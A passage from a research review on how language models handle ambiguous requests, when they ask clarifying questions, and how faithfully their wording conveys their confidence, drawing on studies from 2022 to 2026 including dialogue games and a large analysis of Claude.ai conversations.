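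The third limit is that all ten of Su and Cardie's models date from 2025 or earlier. (The text names the 3.5 versions of Claude Sonnet and Haiku, while an appendix lists the 4.5 versions.) The closest test of 2026 models is *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which gave AmbigQA questions to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without any hint that the questions might be ambiguous. GPT-5 played a user with one reading in mind, who explained it if the model asked and corrected the model if it assumed something else. The test used 1,142 ambiguous questions and 3,649 conversations, one for each reading.

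Both models usually tried to answer at once. GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Opus 4.6 made 0.88. Dutta and colleagues found few repeated or irrelevant questions, but they did not report how often the models asked useful ones, so their results can't be compared with Su and Cardie's asking rate. About 30% of Opus 4.6's conversations and 32% of GPT-5.4's contained no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question. A model that never asked and always picked one of the listed readings would satisfy one simulated user in every 3.2, or 31%, so the newer models' results are about what one would expect from models that almost always guess.

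When GPT-5.4 was told to ask about any ambiguity it detected, its wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation. But it also asked a question that it had already asked, or that the user had already settled, 1.83 times per conversation, and the average conversation more than doubled in length.

### Vague requests in everyday use

People ask chatbots about much more than trivia. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled at random from Claude.ai between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Users typically stated their goals vaguely, though they were more specific when more was at stake.

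The team found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user's request was underspecified and the model misread what the user wanted. That is about 21% of all conversations, or some 52,000 in two weeks of sampled use. In another 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the main source was an underspecified request alone.

In about half of the conversations with friction, users directly repaired the problem, for instance by supplying missing information or correcting the reply, and 61.8% of these repairs had a productive outcome. In the recordings of human conversation, listeners often started the repair by asking "Who?" or "You mean the red one?". With models, users more often had to notice the problem themselves, which takes longer if the first sign of it is a page of unwanted text.

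The study does not show how often Claude asked a clarifying question before going ahead. Its definition of friction includes long rounds of clarification, so asking questions could have added to the 49.7%. The count of misreadings may well be too low, because a wrong guess that the user never noticed would be hard to detect from the conversation.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that Claude classified the conversations and that, to protect privacy, the researchers saw only totals. Shao and colleagues developed their definitions on a public collection of chats. For each definition, they compared Claude Haiku 4.5's labels with their own on ten conversations, and at first the labels matched 56% of the time. They then reworded the definitions until the labels matched perfectly on those same conversations, which is weak evidence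 that they would match on new ones. According to Anthropic, some of the outside researchers' categories that had worked on the public chats proved misleading on real Claude conversations. The 21% figure is therefore a rough estimate, though even half of it would be a lot of misread requests.

### Silent guesses and stated assumptions

A model that rarely asks for clarification may still state which meaning it assumed. Su and Cardie's judge would classify "Sterling Holloway, if you mean the 1967 film" the same way as "Sterling Holloway" alone, because both contain an answer and no question.

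Baan and colleagues hand-sorted the answers that two small models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B, gave to 33 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Between 45% and 54% of the replies at least partly stated the reading they had adopted, for example by beginning "In the US". Another 24–30% gave several answers. Only 15–20%, or about five to seven replies from each model, showed no sign of the ambiguity. Phrases such as "In the US" may be a habit of style rather than a deliberate warning, but they still help the reader. If larger models write in a similar way, much of what Su and Cardie counted as plain answering was more helpful than it looks, though a sample of 33 questions is too small to settle that.

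Few other tests distinguish a silent guess from a stated assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, which tests agents that write research reports, is an exception because it counts stated assumptions separately. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the simulated user corrects a wrong assumption whether or not the model stated it. Shao and colleagues' published categories record whether Claude misread a request, but not whether it had told the user its interpretation. *CLAMBER* doesn't test the choice, because its models only classified queries and wrote clarifying questions when instructed to.

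Silent guesses are especially hard to catch in long, polished replies. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed details such as the time period or the population from research questions. The agents' reports then met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Checking the citations would therefore not reveal that a report covered the wrong population.

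Asking for brevity can also lead a model to leave out which meaning it assumed. Baan and colleagues told models to reply in a single sentence, which cut OLMo2-13B's average answer from 146 words to about 15 and lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points. In four of the five examples they show, the short answer dropped the words that showed how the model had interpreted the question. For instance, a long answer gave the release date of a Harry Potter film "in the United States", and the short one gave only the date. Many users would prefer the shorter answer and not know that anything was missing.

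### When answering is the better choice

The main argument for answering without asking first is that one reading is often far more likely than the others. AmbigQA counts a question as ambiguous if the annotators found more than one answer, even if few people would want the second. According to its labels, someone who asks for the population of Venice in 2018 might mean the population density, and someone who asks how long contestants get to answer on *Jeopardy!* might mean the online test for would-be contestants. Asking about either would be tiresome. Dutta and colleagues' test gives each listed reading its own conversation, so unlikely readings count as much as obvious ones. Real users would probably have to correct these models less often than the simulated users did.

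A model can also cover several readings in one reply. This works well for the two films of *The Jungle Book*, but in Su and Cardie's sample, AmbigQA's ambiguous questions had an average of 4.3 rewritten versions, and a reply that covers them all needs to get them all right. When Su and Cardie asked the models each version separately, without passages, the best model answered every version correctly for only 21.6% of the ambiguous questions.

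Asking a clarifying question helps less when the model doesn't know the answer under any reading. Baan and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the original questions, where the user had one reading in mind, with their accuracy on versions rewritten to make that reading clearer. The rewriting raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%, so a good clarifying question would have helped. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 33.1% to 33.7%, because that model often didn't know the answer whichever meaning the user had in mind. Answering its clarifying question would usually not have helped the user.

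A model that doesn't know the answer may also wrongly treat the question as ambiguous and ask the user to clarify it. In a further experiment, Baan and colleagues showed each model ten of its own draft answers and let it answer, ask or abstain. When a model didn't know a film's cast and its drafts named different actors for the same role, it sometimes asked which adaptation the user meant, though no such adaptations existed.

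These defences are strongest for factual questions with an obvious default reading. They are weaker when the best answer depends on who is asking, because the most common reading may be wrong for a particular person. Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A general answer about antioxidants and alertness would suit many people but could be a poor one for somebody with high blood pressure. They also found signs that models' default replies fit users from Western, educated, rich and democratic countries better than others, although human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this. Users whose circumstances differ from the default have the most to gain from being asked a question, but they may not know to mention those circumstances if the model just gives a general answer.

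## Do models say how sure they are, and does it help the listener?

A model that answers without asking for clarification can still warn the reader that it is unsure, for example by writing "I think it was Sterling Holloway". How useful the warning is depends on how closely three things match: the model's internal uncertainty, the confidence it reports when asked for a number, and the certainty its ordinary prose conveys. Suppose a model names Holloway in six of ten runs, reports 90% confidence when asked, and replies "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake." Its internal confidence is about 60%, but most users see only the reply, which sounds close to certain.

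### Do the words match the model's own confidence?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for the match between prose and internal confidence, which they call faithfulness. For each claim in a reply they estimate two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the reply words it. Confidence comes from putting the same question to the model 20 more times, and is the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. Then

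faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

In the Holloway example, the plain sentence has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.6, so it scores 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, "Probably Sterling Holloway" scores 0.9. Needless hedges and missing hedges both lower the score. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time without a hedge counts as perfectly faithful.

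To compare models that differ in how often they are confident, Yona and colleagues gave equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1. On this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. They tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions, leaving out ambiguous ones. With plain instructions, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge if uncertain, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets. Even then, its hedges tracked its confidence only weakly.

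Later models do slightly better when prompted to reflect on their own uncertainty before wording an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them using prompts of this kind from *MetaFaith* (2025). Over ten datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. The scoring differs a little from the 2024 version, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no obvious leap over two years in which models progressed on other tasks.

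These scores are also less impressive than they look. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that gave every answer the same fifty-fifty hedge would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. The revised score averages over the range of confidence a model actually uses, so a constant hedge in the middle of that range would still score at least 0.75. All three prompted models score below 0.75, so a middling score can't show that a model hedges in the right places.

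Training helps more than prompting. Liu and colleagues trained four small open models to report a confidence number for each sentence, rewarding numbers that matched how consistently the model gave the same answer. The reward counted for more when the model also correctly predicted how well its numbers would match. Another model then turned the numbers into hedges. The two largest models improved without losing accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Both final scores are above the constant-hedge level. On one dataset, the models' reported confidence also matched their internal confidence well at both low and high levels. The poor scores of ordinary models therefore probably reflect how companies train them more than any fixed limit.

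Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored models' written reasoning step by step. They found that training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match between the confidence it expressed and its internal confidence. Prompts that improve this match in other models mostly failed in reasoning models. The results also depended on whether internal confidence was measured from hidden states, token probabilities or resampled steps. Measured from hidden states, a distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful than the larger QwQ-32B (0.77 against 0.73), but measured by resampling, it was slightly less faithful (0.66 against 0.67).

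The same data show why faithful wording isn't enough. The DeepSeek model got 63% of a set of olympiad problems right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its average decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. But its confidence by resampling barely fell either, from 0.73 to 0.65, so even perfectly faithful prose would have sounded fairly sure of answers that were nearly all wrong. (These averages cover the steps of the reasoning, and a model can be consistent about each step and still end up in the wrong place.)

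A model might use a hedge such as "perhaps" for a different level of confidence than people do, but use it consistently, so that readers could learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they computed the model's average internal confidence in sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. A reader who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "likely" in trivia answers would therefore have to relearn this for another subject.

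Most of the models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. It seems safer to read that model's hedges as signs of some doubt than to distinguish between "probably" and "possibly".

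### What readers believe

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers and explanations convey its internal confidence to readers. In two experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia.

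The researchers compared people and models using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, these readers also thought the models were much more accurate than they were. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers to doubt.

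Longer explanations increased people's trust without improving their judgement. In the second experiment, the team had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. People trusted the less certain wordings less, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

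To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most readers knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can act on it, by looking up the answer or explaining what they meant.

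*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people on how they respond to hedged answers to medical questions. According to the paper's summary, people who saw expressions of uncertainty were less likely to rely on the model when they shouldn't and answered more accurately, particularly when the hedge was in the first person, like the one in the title. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing that people accepted the model's answers less often but were no more accurate, which doesn't fit that summary.

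The way an interface displays uncertainty also matters, and more detail isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that they caught more of its errors. Marking uncertainty on relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

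### When a hedge carries information

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and the listener has time to check 40. The table shows three ways the model might use the word "probably".

| Where "probably" appears | Errors among hedged answers | Errors among unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 30 of 100 (30%) | No unhedged answers |
| On 40 answers at random | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
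| On 40 answers, including most of the errors | 25 of 40 (63%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |

If every answer says "probably", the listener has to pick 40 answers to check at random and will find about 12 of the 30 errors. Random hedges are no better, because a hedged answer is as likely to be wrong as an unhedged one. In the last row, the listener checks the hedged answers and finds 25 of the errors in the same amount of time.

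What matters is how much more often the model hedges when it is wrong:

odds of an error after a hedge = odds before × (share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged)

If the model hedges every answer, the fraction is 1 ÷ 1, so a hedge doesn't change the odds of an error, however well calibrated it is. In the last row, the fraction is (25/30) ÷ (15/70), or about 3.9, which raises the odds of an error from 30:70 to 25:15. A blanket warning may help if it makes people check more overall, but it doesn't help them choose which answers to check.

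How close could models come to the last row? Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put the AUC of models' confidence signals on realistic factual questions at about 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

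Yona and her co-authors conclude that a model should usually answer and hedge, so that the reader at least gets the right answers. That seems reasonable, but hedges depend on the same signal as abstentions do. With an AUC of 0.71, the model will hedge many right answers and state many wrong ones without a hedge. They accept this and call the confident errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can reduce. They also want hedges to show the source of the doubt, so that the user can tell whether to explain the question ("It depends on what you meant") or search for the answer ("I do not recall").

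### A puzzle for a person and a model

Poelitz and colleagues tracked uncertainty from the model's beliefs to the listener's decision. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks. An AI Worker can't see the target but sees 24 pieces, many of them alike. The Helper describes a piece and where it should go, and the Worker places a piece. In the part of the game relevant here, the Helper can't see the Worker's board. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the Worker should ask which one.

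The researchers replayed individual turns to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate request, they asked each model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the Helper meant. They could compare this reported belief with the token probabilities behind the actual move only for GPT-4.1, which chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. Its average confidence in the chosen piece was 97% based on token probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.44, and 55% based on reported beliefs, with a calibration error of 0.15.

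So asking the models produced much better calibrated confidence than reading their token probabilities. The ten-choice exam showed the reverse, with weaker models stating far more confidence than their token probabilities showed. Asking for probabilities for every candidate may have helped, since it makes a model consider the alternatives. But the reported beliefs were hardly better at separating right placements from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.65, against 0.64 for the token probabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Calibration was easier to improve, since rescaling the token probabilities was enough to bring their calibration error down to 0.16.

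The reported beliefs became appropriately less certain as instructions got vaguer. The team rewrote the Helper's messages at several levels of detail, from one that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern down to "Place the next piece." Errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the beliefs spread from the equivalent of about four equally likely pieces to about 16 (converted from the published entropies). GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also became much less likely to place a piece.

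When the team kept the instruction the same but filled the board with pieces resembling the target, errors rose from 19% to 50%, yet the model's beliefs barely spread out. With images, the piece the model rated most likely changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. The model was then almost as confident in the look-alike as it had been in the target. Its beliefs spread out when an instruction gave too little detail, but often not when an instruction that seemed adequate fitted several pieces.

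### How often the models asked

The models seldom asked for clarification when they were unsure. The table gives the share of turns on which each model asked, both when it saw the board and pieces as images and when it read a description of them. The last two columns split about 220 of the image turns by whether the Worker in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece.

| Model | Images | Text | Images, recorded piece wrong | Images, recorded piece right |
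|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 22.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

When the models placed a piece using images, they chose the wrong one between a third and nearly half of the time, so even GPT-5 asked much less often than it needed to. GPT-5 was the only model that clearly asked more when a question would have helped, and it did so only with images. With text, it asked on 29% of the turns where the recorded piece was wrong and 27% of those where it was right. The newest model, GPT-5.5, asked less than GPT-5 but also made fewer mistakes. When the models asked, they nearly always named the piece causing the trouble.

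All three models were more likely to hold back from placing a piece when their reported beliefs were more spread out. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that less confident models consult an expert more. But spread predicted errors only weakly. If the models had hedged whenever their beliefs were more spread out than usual, they would have hedged on 57–68% of the wrong placements made with images, but also on 41–46% of the right ones. By the formula above, a hedge from GPT-5.5, the best of the three, would have multiplied the odds of an error by only about 1.7.

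### What the listeners did

To see how this affects people, Poelitz and colleagues had 210 UK adults each judge a series of recorded placements from the Helper's side. After reading the conversation and the Worker's message, participants could accept the move, have it undone, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right. The five groups of participants differed in the Worker's messages they read or in whether they could see the board.

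| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description plus hedges on actual errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description plus hedges from the model's own beliefs | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

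With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. The Worker had often just repeated the Helper's words, which sounded like understanding but gave no evidence of it. Adding a description and well-placed hedges roughly halved how often people accepted wrong placements. People who read the revised messages distinguished right placements from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

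For the third row, the researchers added hedges using their knowledge of which placements were wrong, which a real model would not have. They hedged about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For the fourth row, they used a rule that a real system could follow, adding the same hedge whenever the spread of GPT-4.1's reported beliefs exceeded a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that hedges would appear about as often as errors did in the full set of recordings.

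That rule hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the placements were wrong. By the formula, hearing one of these hedges should have multiplied the odds of an error by only about 1.3. On the recorded turns used for the study, the AUC of the model's reported beliefs was 0.5, the same as guessing, although it had been 0.65 over the full set. The look-alikes are a likely reason. When a Worker confidently picks the wrong spiral, its beliefs are concentrated, so the rule doesn't hedge that error.

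People treated these hedges as they should treat reliable ones, even though the hedges were unreliable. When the rule added a hedge to a correct placement, acceptance fell to 49%, from 87% among people who had read only the description. When it added a hedge to a wrong placement, acceptance fell less, from 57% to 41%. When it added no hedge to a wrong placement, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people who have seen some hedges find a message without one reassuring.

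It is less certain that the model's own hedges did any harm. People who saw them did clearly worse than people who saw hedges on the actual errors, but not significantly differently from people who saw descriptions alone. Participants were also judging recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game. In a live game, a Helper might have resolved some of the false alarms with another message.

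The effect of the descriptions alone may be the more practical finding. They account for about half of the fall in accepted errors, from 78% to 57%, and people still accepted correct placements as often as before. A message saying that the Worker has placed the pink piece with the clockwise spiral works like a stated assumption. The model doesn't need to detect its own error, because the Helper knows which piece was meant and can see the mismatch. Descriptions would help much less with doubt about facts than with doubt about what someone meant, since a person who asks who voiced Kaa usually has nothing to check the name against.

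## Do models and people ask at the same moments?

The fairest way to compare when people and models ask questions is to put both in the same conversation. Researchers take a recording of two people, stop it just before one of them speaks, and have a model write the next message from the same history. They check whether the model asked a question where the person did. This treats the person's choice as the standard, although the recording doesn't show whether that choice was wise.

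*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison, had people and models label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" X or Y without letting them ask questions. Some tasks did not reveal whether the label depended on the animal or on the outdoor location. Given up to 20 labelled examples, the best OpenAI model of the time worked out the rule more accurately than people did. But when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, people got every item right after just two examples, and the models did not. People seem to share some defaults that those models lacked, and they have less reason to ask when they can guess what a partner has in mind.

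### Building in Minecraft

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) compared people and models on a building game in a Minecraft-like world. One player, the Architect, sees a target structure and types instructions to the other, the Builder, who places coloured blocks without seeing the target. The Architect can see what the Builder does but cannot place blocks.

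Earlier teams had labelled the questions in the recordings and the phrases that could refer to more than one thing. Madge and colleagues merged the two sets of labels for 100 dialogues, which contain 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?" The paper gives these as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but its total of 3,343 utterances would make them 5.4% and 6.5%. The published percentages imply a total of about 5,900, so Madge and colleagues may have divided by a count of smaller units. Either way, 77% of the dialogues contained a clarification question and 75% a confirmation question.

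Hardly any of these questions were about ambiguous wording. Madge and colleagues identified 40 phrases that could refer to two or more things, 24 to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the game world. No Builder asked directly about any of the 16, and only one of the 24 was even loosely related to a later clarification question.

In most of these cases, not asking was a good choice. Many of the ambiguous phrases expressed approval, as in "that's perfect", where "that" might mean the last block or the whole structure. The difference didn't matter, so a question would have wasted both players' time. Other ambiguous phrases came from the Builder, who asked "like this?" to invite the Architect to correct any mistakes.

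Builders asked about the task instead. If the Architect gave the colour and number of blocks but not their direction, the Builder might ask how to orient them. Builders also interrupted to guess upcoming instructions, with questions such as "are we going to repeat what we did on the other side?"

Madge and colleagues then had several models take the next turn at each labelled point. The best model asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous phrases that referred to the game world, such as "the red end", while the people asked about none. The models also asked sensible questions about missing colours and directions, but they never asked "like that?" to check finished work or tried to anticipate a pattern. Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more than people about ambiguous words and less about the task, though they support the claim about the task with examples rather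 than a count.

The study also encouraged the models, but not the people, to ask questions. The models' instructions required a question if anything was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a slot for one. Madge and colleagues tested the models only where a person had asked a question or the wording was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the models would have asked needless questions elsewhere.

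### "The same thing on the other side"

In one dialogue, the Builder had finished part of a structure when the Architect typed "now the same thing on the other side". The instruction doesn't specify how much of the structure to repeat, which side the Architect means, or whether to mirror the blocks or copy them unchanged.

Mirroring and copying give different results. For example, an L shape seen from above might have blocks at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), where the first number is the distance east of the centre and the second is the distance south. Its mirror image on the west side has blocks at (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, 1), with the foot of the L at the end farther from the centre. Sliding the original blocks west puts them at (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), with the foot at the nearer end. "The other side" might also mean north or south.

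The human Builder started building without asking anything. The Architect replied "that but on the other side", and the Builder had to make extensive changes. At the same point, a model asked whether the instruction meant mirroring the blocks across the vertical plane that separates east from west. A "yes" would have settled which side to build on and how to arrange the blocks. Going ahead may have been the usual human choice, but it was a poor one here, at least in hindsight.

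Still, nobody answered the model's question, because the researchers were replaying a finished game. An Architect used to "left" and "right" might have struggled with a question about planes and coordinates, but Madge and colleagues did not measure whether any of the models' questions would have helped.

Guessing did less damage in another dialogue, where the Architect asked for one block on each side of "the previous one". A model asked which block the Architect meant. The Builder instead guessed and built around the wrong block, the Architect typed "not the one you just placed", and the Builder corrected the mistake and asked "like that?" The wording was ambiguous in both dialogues, but this wrong guess involved only a couple of blocks, so asking first would have saved little.

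### Did reasoning make models ask more?

Madge and colleagues also tested whether models ask more questions when they reason before replying. The table shows the total number of questions for each set-up and how many addressed one of the 16 phrases about the game world.

| Set-up | Questions in total | Relevant questions about the 16 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
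| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of reasoning | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

The models asked questions at between 63% and 87% of the 440 labelled points, assuming each model replied once at every point. Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning raises the number and relevance of questions. The figures fit this conclusion, but the evidence is thin. The example they showed Llama 2 ended with the Builder asking which of three blue blocks the Architect meant, so it may have taught the model to ask rather than to reason. They also count the two Llama 3 models as reasoning models, although Meta released both as ordinary instruction-following models. The relevance scores come from a single judge and differ by at most five questions.

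### What if a model asked exactly when people did?

Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, tested whether it would help a model to ask questions when people do. They used CoDraw, a game in which a Teller describes a clip-art scene and a Drawer recreates it from 58 pieces, choosing the size, position and direction of each. Their Drawer model was a small neural network with about 3.3 million parameters, far simpler than a chatbot, so the results are better evidence about whether human timing can help a model in principle than about current models.

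They measured the model's uncertainty about size by its entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each size. Entropy is zero if the model is certain, and about 1.58 bits if small, medium and large are equally likely. A model that gives "medium" 90% and the other two 5% each has an entropy of 0.57 bits.

The model's uncertainty about sizes, positions and pieces barely predicted when human Drawers asked questions. Testoni and Fernández scored the prediction by average precision, which is high if most of the turns predicted to have questions did have them. The model's uncertainty scored 0.19, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

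One likely reason is that people are themselves inconsistent about when they ask. Testoni and Fernández studied opening instructions that mentioned a piece but left out a detail. When the size was missing, 23% of Drawers asked a question, but only about 6% asked about size. When the location was missing, 49% asked something and about 24% asked about location. People did respond to gaps, since only 8% asked anything after an instruction that gave both size and location for a single piece. But most went ahead without asking, perhaps because they expected the Teller to add the detail later. We can't tell from the transcripts who was waiting for the detail and who hadn't noticed it was missing.

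Testoni and Fernández then let the model ask about size at different moments and supplied the correct answer each time. The scene score, out of 5, measures how closely the drawing matches the target.

| When the model asked | Sizes correct | Scene score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| When the human Drawer had asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| When a network trained on human questions chose to ask | 80.1% | 3.34 |
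| When its own entropy was above 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| When its own entropy was above 0.3 | 87.3% | 3.40 |

Asking when people had asked made almost no difference. The model did best at the lowest threshold, partly because it asked more questions, about 3.5 per game compared with one at the highest. But when Testoni and Fernández compared methods at equal numbers of questions, using the model's own uncertainty to decide when to ask still worked better than using the network trained on human questions, which did about as well as asking at random.

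A question helps by filling a gap in the asker's knowledge, and this model's gaps differed from people's. The moments when people asked were therefore poor times for the model to ask, but not necessarily for the people, whose own drawings scored 4.42.

### Supporting, teaching and persuading

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared when people and GPT-3.5 ask questions in conversations where asking is part of the listener's job. They used 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own message from the same conversation history. GPT-4 then labelled the messages, separating clarifying questions from follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the listener has already understood.

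| Conversations | People clarified | GPT-3.5 clarified | People followed up | GPT-3.5 followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

In the lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers, but often at different points. To measure this, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

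κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because clarifying questions are rare. Suppose a person and a model each ask a clarifying question on 30 of 1,000 turns, and both ask on 10 of them. They agree on 96% of turns, mostly because neither asks. If they asked at random at the same rates, they would still agree on 94.2%, so kappa is only (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. GPT-3.5's kappa with the teachers was 0.17 for follow-up questions and 0.004 for clarifying questions.

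People don't agree closely with each other either. Shaikh and colleagues showed therapists and counsellors 50 points in the emotional-support conversations, and two of them replied at each point. Their kappa was 0.36 for follow-up questions, compared with 0.12 between GPT-3.5 and the original supporters. It was 0.48 for clarifying questions, but the replies contained only four of these questions. With so few, a kappa of 0.48 is possible only if one set of replies contained one clarifying question, the other contained three, and they coincided once.

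So, at least for follow-up questions, the model's timing differed from people's more than people's timing differed from each other's. The supporters were crowd workers who had completed a tutorial, and Shaikh and colleagues did not check whether their questions helped the person seeking support. The study therefore shows when trained listeners usually ask questions, but not whether those are the best moments to ask.

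Telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, but not to overuse them, changed how often it asked more reliably than when it asked. In the emotional-support conversations, clarifying questions rose from 0% to 1.2% of its messages, but they coincided with the supporters' clarifying questions slightly less often than chance. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the supporters' rate, though agreement with the supporters on when to ask them also improved, from 0.12 to 0.26.

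### The effect of preference training

Companies usually tune a language model first on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements about which of two replies is better (preference training). Shaikh and colleagues saved ten versions of the open model Mistral 7B during each stage and tested them on the emotional-support conversations. Agreement with people on when to clarify showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning, but fell as preference training went on, with a correlation of −0.78.

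They also tested versions of Llama 7B tuned on people's judgements. The untuned model clarified in 3.0% of messages, almost exactly the human rate, and its kappa was 0.14. Fine-tuning lowered the rate to 2.2% and left kappa unchanged. After preference training, the rate was 2.1% or 2.6%, depending on the method, but kappa fell to 0.05 or 0.07. In these models, preference training seems to have affected when they asked more than how often. The exact values are uncertain, though, because the models asked so few clarifying questions.

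One possible cause is the training data. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Training on such pairs makes a model slightly less likely to ask questions, including useful ones.

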